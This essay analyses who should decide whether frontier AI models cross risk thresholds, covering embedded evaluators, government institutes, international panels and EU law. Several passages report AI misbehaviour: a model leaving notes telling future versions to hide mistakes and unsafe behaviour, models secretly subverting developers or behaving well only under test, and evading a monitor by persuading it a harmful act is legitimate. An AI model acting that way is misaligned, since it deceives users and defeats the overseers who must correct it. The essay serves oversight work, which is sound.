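In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same.

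Reuters reported in mid-October that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One source in the Reuters story, which NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR published proposals for developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

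Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). First-tier evaluators get the access Anthropic decides they need for a narrow investigation, and they can publish only with its approval. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may demand certain redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and only METR is in it. SecureBio, the organisation best placed to judge a biological threshold, is in the first tier and so has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access once SecureBio's current review is finished, and that it eventually wants several evaluators in the top tier.

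OpenAI had already tried independent evaluation on a small scale. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks in the summer, according to CNA. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

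On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the pilot with the three later arrangements whose terms are best known.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One from each | Six | Six | Not stated |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | No end date stated | Four months | Not stated |
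| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; pre-approved staff | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from one large training run |
| Redaction right | Sensitive information | Categories set in advance; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information |
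| Freedom to publish | Broad summary only; no independent disclosure of redactions | No veto by Anthropic; METR may dispute redactions publicly | Two reports; Apollo may explain how redactions affect them | After redaction |
| Findings that bind the developer | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic's agreement is the most generous, and it also bars the six evaluators from sharing what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects trade secrets but prevents other METR staff from checking the team's reasoning against the full evidence.

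The new terms let Anthropic redact less than the terms under which METR published its study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence missing from that study might still have been left out, because confidential intellectual property is one of the categories Anthropic can still remove. METR might now be able to describe such evidence in general terms, which it couldn't do before. Anthropic has the right to decide what belongs in each category, and the embedded team's first reports will show how it uses that right.

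Anthropic does not share details of the architecture with evaluators because they also work with its competitors and because it thinks architecture is rarely relevant to risk. It can approve an exception if the architecture is relevant. This is reasonable for most questions, but evaluators would have to know enough about the architecture to realise that they should ask for an exception.

In early December Amodei published a second essay on slowing the pace of AI development. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, an issue of the thezvi newsletter, the essay set out five elements Amodei wants in AI legislation and the steps Anthropic has taken towards them on its own. The agreements remain voluntary.

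### The evaluators' own conditions

The evaluators and their allies stated what they wanted before any of the autumn contracts existed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets out five conditions. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of Transluce and several other evaluation organisations.

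The first condition is independence, which means that a developer may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings. METR meets this condition, while Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies, appears to fail it. Goodfire's independence is less clear. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in its favour, but thezvi still thinks its work looks like a contract job for OpenAI.

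Second, developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where their conclusions differ. OpenAI signed a good number, four at once, but its first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards, so nobody will be examining whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic has evaluators for more kinds of risk, but only one of them has deep access.

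The contracts have improved most on the third condition, transparency, but they still fall well short of it. The signatories accept redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to the board without going through management. The reported agreements neither set a date for publishing redacted material nor give evaluators direct access to the board. Granting that access would place very little burden on a developer and reveal no secrets. At OpenAI, it would let evaluators speak to the people who can reverse the chief executive's decision.

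Fourth, the signatories want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Neither company has reported such a guarantee. METR's outside funding gives it some protection, but a developer could still retaliate by declining to renew its agreement with METR.

The last condition is that the evaluator has the same access as the developer's own highly privileged staff, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic comes close to meeting this condition, except for access to the architecture, but OpenAI does not.

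### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a feature worth copying. Apollo will not give a general opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe. It will test four named claims, which thezvi reproduces from its announcement and which amount to the following:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no reason to practise subversion, which means secretly working against their developer's intentions.
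2. Models don't resort to it even in demanding tests and under deliberate attempts to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
4. If a model did plan something of the kind, OpenAI could detect the reasoning that led to it.

Naming the specific claims to be tested makes it harder for either side to change the question afterwards, and it clarifies what evidence the evaluator needs. For example, a single confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use, but Apollo would need extensive records of how OpenAI's staff use the models to support that claim.

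The outcome of an assessment depends heavily on which models and periods the claims cover. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for future versions with instructions to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessment covering that training run would start with serious evidence against the claim about training, but one that began a few months later might not. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits access to agreed models and evaluation periods. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering.

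The agreement gives Apollo much of what the claims require, including training data, results from intermediate checkpoints and the models' written reasoning. The reported terms also let Apollo query the checkpoints, but they don't mention access to the models' internals, which Apollo wanted. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that outsiders need this access to detect a deceptive model that could recognise tests and behave well only during them. It warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Goodfire will study the internals, and it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The two organisations would do better work if Apollo could at least see Goodfire's results.

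The method would transfer easily to capability thresholds, although Apollo's list includes no claims about them. Such a claim might be "this model, with the developer's best tools, cannot break into hardened systems without human guidance", and the evaluator would report whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or leaves it open.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's programme

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly that it doesn't provide the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, if an employee OpenAI hasn't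 approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and they have a procedure for getting a formal company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers accepted independent assessment of their safety controls.

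The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues about agreed subjects would not have ordinary employee access. Korbak's dismissal doesn't make his description of the terms less accurate. OpenAI is also right that the programme goes well beyond the summer pilot. Apollo has six people for four months, whereas METR and Redwood had two for three weeks, and it can tell the public how redactions affect its conclusions.

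The restriction on staff conversations is the most damaging because it lets OpenAI choose whom the evaluators hear from. Apollo can suggest names, but an outsider rarely knows which engineers have unfavourable results. OpenAI may have reasons for the restriction other than secrecy. Shortly before the announcement, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and lawyers usually want to control what employees say during a lawsuit.

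### How they do on the five tests

The evaluators' main strength is skill. Few government offices could have written METR's 20 October review of the misalignment claims in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. One benchmark was supposed to indicate whether a model could evade monitoring, but it missed tricks such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. After reading the private version of the report, METR also thought two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier than the public evidence suggested.

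Independent evaluation organisations are also quick. METR's team was inside Anthropic 33 days after Altman answered Amodei's proposal, and OpenAI had signed with four organisations within 65 days. A legislature would probably still have been taking evidence at that point. An evaluator that already has access can start on a new model without negotiating again, if the agreement covers that model.

Evaluation organisations do badly on appointment and removal because the developer chooses which one to hire. It can pick the one whose methods it likes, limit the assignment to tests it expects to pass, and let the contract lapse. The organisations do choose their own staff, and Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. Anthropic's policy requires its Trust to approve the reviewers of its risk reports, and developers should extend that safeguard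 to embedded evaluators.

METR takes no fees from developers, so it has less of a financial conflict of interest than evaluators that depend on developers for income. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that owns no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the ownership and financial criteria, but its operational independence is doubtful because it cannot assess an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

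Evaluators have only partial access, even when that access is good, and only partial freedom to publish. Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR's embedded team publishes, but for most other evaluators the developer still approves the text or controls much of the evidence. Readers also can't see any criticism that an evaluator left out in order to be invited back.

Evaluators fail the authority test because they have no power to make a developer act on their findings. If METR's team concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could publish the finding and continue as before. Anthropic compares evaluators to the examiners whom banking supervisors station in the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change.

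### Promising in advance to accept a finding

Evaluators lack the authority to decide that a threshold has been crossed, but a developer could grant it by contract. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the standard form of a safety promise: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. The developer normally decides whether the "if" is true. It could instead promise to put Y in place whenever a named evaluator finds that the model has X.

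A developer's promise to accept an evaluator's finding would mean little if the developer could revise it during the evaluation, and the record of earlier promises is not encouraging. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of risk and safeguards by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, although its policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. Dropping an outdated requirement may have been reasonable.

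To hold, the promise would need at least these terms:

- The contract fixes the threshold's wording, the decision rule and the safeguards that follow, and no change applies to a model already in training.
- The evaluator has enough access to decide, and if the developer withholds evidence, the evaluator may assume that it is unfavourable.
- Safeguards start within days of a finding and stay in place during any appeal.
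- The developer can't end the contract while an assessment is under way, or for a year after an adverse finding.
- Someone other than the evaluator can enforce the promise.

The last term matters because a nonprofit with a few dozen staff is unlikely to sue a company whose cooperation it needs. The developer could put the promise in its safety framework, so that California could use SB 53 to penalise it for ignoring the finding.

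The penalty would probably be too small. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week and a finding would delay it by six weeks. Ignoring the finding would be worth $600 million to the developer, against a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A $1 billion deposit, held by a third party and forfeited if the developer ignored a finding, would exceed that gain. A company that intended to keep its promise would lose only the use of the money.

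The promise should also require the developer to apply stronger safeguards if either it or the evaluator finds that a model has crossed the threshold. If the evaluator finds that a model is below the threshold, the developer should still have to decide for itself. This would keep the developer liable for wrongly concluding that a model is below the threshold, and it would stop companies from treating a lenient evaluator's report as permission.

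Developers now share embarrassing information with evaluators partly because this has no automatic consequences. Even under a good contract, if a finding could delay a release, developers would have more reason to limit evaluators' access and to choose an evaluator known for high standards of proof. Using two evaluators would help, with the developer choosing one and another party, such as Anthropic's Trust, choosing the other. If either found that the threshold had been crossed, the safeguards would apply until the two resolved their disagreement.

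The evaluators might also refuse the job. As the deciding body, they would have to decide close cases instead of reporting that a crossing is "plausible", defend their findings on appeal, and perhaps pay damages for a mistake. A small nonprofit would need insurance or an indemnity before it could accept that risk.

A contract to accept an evaluator's decision in advance could give the evaluator real authority over a willing developer for as long as the contract lasted. It would be a good way to test the procedure, and a single large developer could sign one next month. But it would not bind developers that declined to sign, whose models may most need an outside decision.

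## Government AI institutes and international panels as the deciding body

A state can bind developers that would never sign such a contract, so its AI institute is an obvious candidate for the deciding body. The British and American institutes are the most experienced, but neither can order a developer to hand over a model. During 2026, the British institute gained influence and the American one lost much of its independence.

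### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. No Act of Parliament created it, so ministers can change its duties, move it or close it without a vote. They have since reorganised the departments around it. The Cabinet Office released *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital and culture.

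Developers let the institute test their models under voluntary agreements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The full agreements aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer could stop the institute from publishing a result.

Ministers also have a say in publication. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham around the start of December 2026 about the growing risks from AI, and he asked it to publish the letter. A prime minister who disliked the letter could presumably have kept it private. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken this letter and a cyberattack on the Department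 for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

The institute's standing has risen, but that does not let it compel a developer to do anything. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget gave it another £120 million. Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, and it is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

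The committee of MPs wouldn't give the institute that power either. Under the committee's proposal, as reported in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The institute would therefore remain a tester and adviser even under a much tougher law. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its access depends on developers' goodwill, which it might lose the first time a regulator used its evidence to stop a release.

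### The American center and the Super Intelligence Force

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department set up the American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is in keeping with an order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes.

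Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the center's parent institute has also served as its acting director since then. By August, Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

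The center still publishes general advice. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the list includes independent external auditors. Such advice offends no particular company, but a deciding body has to publish findings about named models, which the center has stopped doing.

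Accounts from unnamed sources agree that the center's reporting line has also moved towards the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an account from The Information in which three senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier.

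President Trump announced a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

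According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter includes reviewing how the government learns of breaches and other AI incidents, and recommending stronger responses "under existing authorities". Those authorities might be broader than they sound. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue another.

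For now, the Force has given CAISI no new powers and has put another group of senior officials between its testers and any decision. Some people see an advantage, since a small office close to the president might get more attention and money. But Clayton's task is to keep the United States ahead, and he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials with that task have a strong stake in any finding that a leading American model has crossed a threshold that would delay it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that these appointments present model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy.

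Congress could change this. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for extensive oversight of AI companies. From January, the new committee chairs could demand the unpublished evaluations, but they couldn't easily stop a president from interfering with the center.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
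| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own |
| Place in government | Ministerial department, with close ties to the Cabinet Office and cyber agency | Commerce Department, with senior staff reportedly answering to the White House |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Publishes some evaluations; full terms with developers not public | Issues guidance but stopped publishing evaluations |
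| Power over a developer | None | None |

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The British institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show that this evidence can be very good, but much work remains before anyone can call it a determination. In April 2026 the institute had the model attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later version did so in 6 of 10.

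A long chain of steps makes a better test than a single question. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only an agent's final answer and could miss a huge mistake along the way. With 32 steps, the testers can also see how far failed attempts got.

Each version made only ten attempts, though, so their true success rates are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes and about 26% to 88% for six. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the later one would still be at least three ahead about 18% of the time by chance. The improvement was probably real, but these results aren't enough to establish it.

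How much that matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is that a model *can* take over such a network, the first clean success in April crossed it, and the May result made no difference. An attacker can also keep trying. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and one that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 50% chance. If the threshold requires success in most attempts, April's result falls below it and May's above it, but both intervals include 50%.

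OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a useful comparison, although it doesn't apply to Anthropic's Mythos. The threshold concerns many hardened real-world systems, whereas the institute tested Mythos on one simulated network with no active defenders. To determine whether Mythos had reached that level, a deciding body would also need tests on more and better-defended targets, evidence that the model could find new flaws, and a rule for how often it has to succeed. The institute reported what Mythos could do but did not determine that it had crossed any developer's threshold.

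Kapoor's criticism also applies to the other end of the process. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, so a body that relied on the institute's results would also have to defend the institute's methods against a developer's lawyers.

### Has an institute changed a developer's mind?

No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a determination because of a government institute's result. The closest cases concern safeguards. When the British institute found a general way around the cyber protections on GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the protections but not the model's classification. OpenAI also invited government agencies to test Astra, but it attributed the Critical finding to its own investigation.

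Government institutes may well influence developers' findings in private. A company that changed its finding from "not crossed" to "crossed" after a warning from government testers would not have to explain why, and might prefer to take the credit. Developers could make such influence easy to detect in future by recording a provisional finding before they see the institute's results and publishing it with the final one.

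Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised a related doubt with the Associated Press, asking what role government testing plays if companies build their own evaluation systems and also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that governments have information that private evaluators don't.

### Secrets, ministers and goodwill

Some tests need people with security clearances. American law treats much information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret as soon as someone produces it, so a private evaluator can't lawfully write the answer key for a thorough test. This is why Anthropic worked with the US nuclear security agency on the problem. Cleared staff can also read intelligence about which groups want a biological weapon and what is stopping them, which helps when a threshold depends on how much a model adds to an attacker's existing abilities.

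On 22 October 2026, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. Cyber agencies see real attacks as they happen, so an institute that works closely with them can compare what a model does in a test with what attackers are doing. Public funding also makes the institute less dependent on the developers it tests.

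The same closeness to government creates the main weakness. An institute that gets most of its secret information from intelligence agencies may be unable to explain its findings, and a developer would struggle to challenge evidence it isn't allowed to see. Appeal judges with security clearance could help in individual cases, but the public would still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

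Ministers also want investment and better public services from developers. Since 2025 the British government has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that combine these aims with safety research. The MPs' committee estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it wants to turn Britain's expertise in testing into an export industry. Selling AI assurance abroad could encourage strict testing, because foreign customers would pay for a strict examiner's approval, but it could also give Britain a reason not to alarm the companies that buy it.

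Companies might give the institute less access once its findings could delay a release, as they might with private evaluators. A legal right to access would solve this for companies within British jurisdiction, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mainly in the United States. Britain could keep their products off its market but would struggle to inspect a model they used only internally. The US government might also object to its most valuable companies sharing their secrets with a foreign state.

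Most of the leading developers are within the US government's jurisdiction, but the officials in charge of the American center could block a finding before it became public. The British institute would be easier to turn into a trustworthy deciding body, but less able to enforce its decisions. It would need a statute that gives its director a fixed term, lets it demand models and records, and requires it to publish each determination without asking a minister. Without those changes, Britain would do better to follow the MPs' plan and have another body decide using the institute's evidence.

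### What the international bodies may do

No national institute can speak for every country that a dangerous model might harm. Four international arrangements are sometimes mentioned as alternatives.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, publish one report a year, and update the Assembly up to twice a year. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel's mandate excludes military uses. That exclusion would cause difficulty for a deciding body, because a model that can break into hardened systems would interest armies.

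The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write it, and the British institute provides the secretariat. They have assessed the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI once a year since January 2025, with shorter updates in between. Bengio and colleagues list 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD among its backers. In an article on the first update, they reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released models with extra protections because the companies could neither prove nor rule out serious biological risks. They relayed the companies' conclusions but made no finding of their own on any of the models, and their mandate does not extend to making one.

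Government institutes also have a network, which began in 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and have run joint tests, but have no fixed timetable for publishing them. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies recognised that the network could help make results easier to compare. The signatories, who met on 9 November, also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

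Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI signed that declaration, but the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can comply without changing its practices.

Shared methods also have a drawback, since a flaw in a test affects every institute that uses it. Participants at a workshop that the British institute held with the OECD warned against groupthink about which risks matter, according to the workshop summary, which is also titled *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*.

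The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) comes closest to asking for an international deciding body. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the joint statement, which was published on 21 September. By October, nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement on independent evaluation, presumably this one, according to a Finnish foreign ministry figure reported by Jefferson Public Radio. The signatories call for mandatory testing before release, and for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

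That last phrase makes sense only if somebody has already determined that a threshold has been crossed. If developers continue to decide this, governments will meet only when a company announces that its own model is dangerous.

| Candidate | Present task | Publication | What it lacks as an emergency committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Summarise non-military research | Annual report, updates up to twice a year | Authority to judge one model; access to secret evidence |
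| International AI Safety Report | Summarise evidence on capabilities and risks | Annual report with shorter updates | A legal mandate; a way to convene within days |
| Network of institutes | Compare and improve tests | No fixed timetable | A decision rule; protection from members' governments |
| Joint statement | Ask states to consider a new institution | Single statement | The institution itself |

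### Building an emergency committee

The four could supply different parts of one procedure, if states agreed to a short treaty or at least a detailed memorandum. It might work like this:

1. Any two institutes in the network can open a case. The head of the organisation can do so too, but can't block them. This would avoid the WHO's problem of a committee that only the Director-General can convene.
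2. The developer's home institute and one foreign institute test the model on the developer's premises and see its internal results. They have perhaps two weeks, and temporary safeguards apply in the meantime.
3. About nine experts with clearance, from a standing roster, estimate the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The home state can nominate one more, who takes part in the discussion but gives no estimate.
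4. A named official makes the determination within days and publishes the reasons, with any dissents.
5. Each member state then applies safeguards that it accepted in advance.

The UN panel could supply some of the roster, but membership shouldn't qualify anyone automatically. Its 40 members represent many fields and regions, and few will have tested a model for dangerous cyber abilities. Developers could also use members' public positions to challenge adverse findings. The panel's head, for example, signed September's open letter on standards for independent evaluators. That seems a good cause to support, but a developer would certainly bring it up.

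The International AI Safety Report would be most useful between emergencies, when it could propose clearer thresholds and review each year whether past determinations had held up. It would be poorly suited to making fast decisions, because a report backed by 30 governments depends on slow consultation.

The organisation's funding would need separate protection. If the United States or China paid a large share of the budget, it could threaten the organisation as it has threatened other international bodies. A levy that member states collected from developers at home would be safer than annual contributions.

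### Why states might refuse

International inspection would be riskiest for the states whose companies build the leading models, because foreign experts, some of whom might come from rival powers, would examine commercial and military secrets. A host state would probably insist on vetoing individual inspectors. The veto would do little harm if the state had to choose from a long roster and couldn't reject everyone.

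The objection about rivals would be much weaker if the United States and China both accepted the procedure, but that looks unlikely. Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, and in February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members.

Many people compare a future AI body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers something similar within the UN. enikos.gr's *AI*, a report on his Politico interview, adds that he would leave its exact place open so that some states don't reject it just because it is part of the UN.

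The International Atomic Energy Agency is an encouraging precedent for inspection but not for enforcement. Its inspectors can weigh uranium, and its board can find a country in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. AI inspectors would have nothing as easy to measure, and the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, would have the same veto. An AI treaty should therefore specify in advance which safeguards follow a determination that a threshold has been crossed, so that no later vote is needed.

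Countries without leading developers may object for a different reason. They could lose access to a useful model because experts elsewhere found it too dangerous, while the developer's home government continued to use it. The joint statement promises stronger oversight without widening the gap in access to AI, which is hard to do when the safeguard is a restricted release. If they don't host the company, these countries also bear little of the loss from a false alarm, so the host state will suspect them of voting for caution too readily. Probability estimates from named experts would be harder to dismiss than a vote of governments.

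Some supporters would start without the two largest powers. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries working with California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest companies to accept guidelines like those in the statement. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, doubts that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI can work until the United States has one of its own.

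A coalition that included Britain, Japan, Canada and much of Europe could require an outside determination of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold before the model is sold in its markets, and few developers would give up that many customers to avoid one. The coalition would have much less influence over a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company trained in the United States and never intended to sell.

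## Statutory regulators and licensed auditors as the deciding body

The European Union sets conditions for selling advanced AI models in its market, and several American states have passed laws about the companies that build them. Most of these laws let the developer decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. Some require the developer to pay an outsider to check that it followed its own framework, but the outsider cannot overrule its decision about the threshold. The EU's AI Act goes further, as would a bill in the US Congress.

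### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

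*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how a general-purpose AI model comes to be classified as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

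The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the condition. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the classification stands. The presumption therefore works like an early-warning level that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

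The Commission can already determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but this threshold measures how advanced a model is and is a poor indicator of any particular danger. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly have crossed it long before August 2026, and its classification would not have changed when OpenAI placed it at Critical. The thresholds for particular dangers are in the developers' own frameworks, because the Code of Practice lets each signatory define its own risk tiers.

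### From an alert to an order

Other powers in the Act come closer to what a deciding body needs. The Commission chooses the members of the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. Suppose they suspected that a model on sale in Europe could carry out Critical-level cyberattacks, and its developer had concluded that it could not. The case could proceed like this:

1. If the panel needs documents from the developer, it asks the Commission to demand them.
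2. The panel sends a "qualified alert", with its facts and reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
3. The AI Office informs a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may then demand more information.
4. The AI Office tests the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so, possibly from the panel. The Commission can require technical access, including to source code.
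5. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. If the developer refuses, the Commission hears its side and can fine it. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion. If a six-week delay would cost that company $600 million in sales, it would risk a fine of twice that amount by ignoring the Commission.

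The fifth step is close to a determination, although it concerns the risk as a whole and not just the model's abilities. The Commission "may" act on an alert but doesn't have to, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing a case. But the panel can issue an alert on its own initiative, unlike the WHO's emergency committees. The Act applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover a purely internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

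There appears to be no public record yet of a qualified alert, a contested classification or a fine under these powers, though four months is a short time for a new regulator. But Astra reached Critical during those months, and nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the panel considered an alert.

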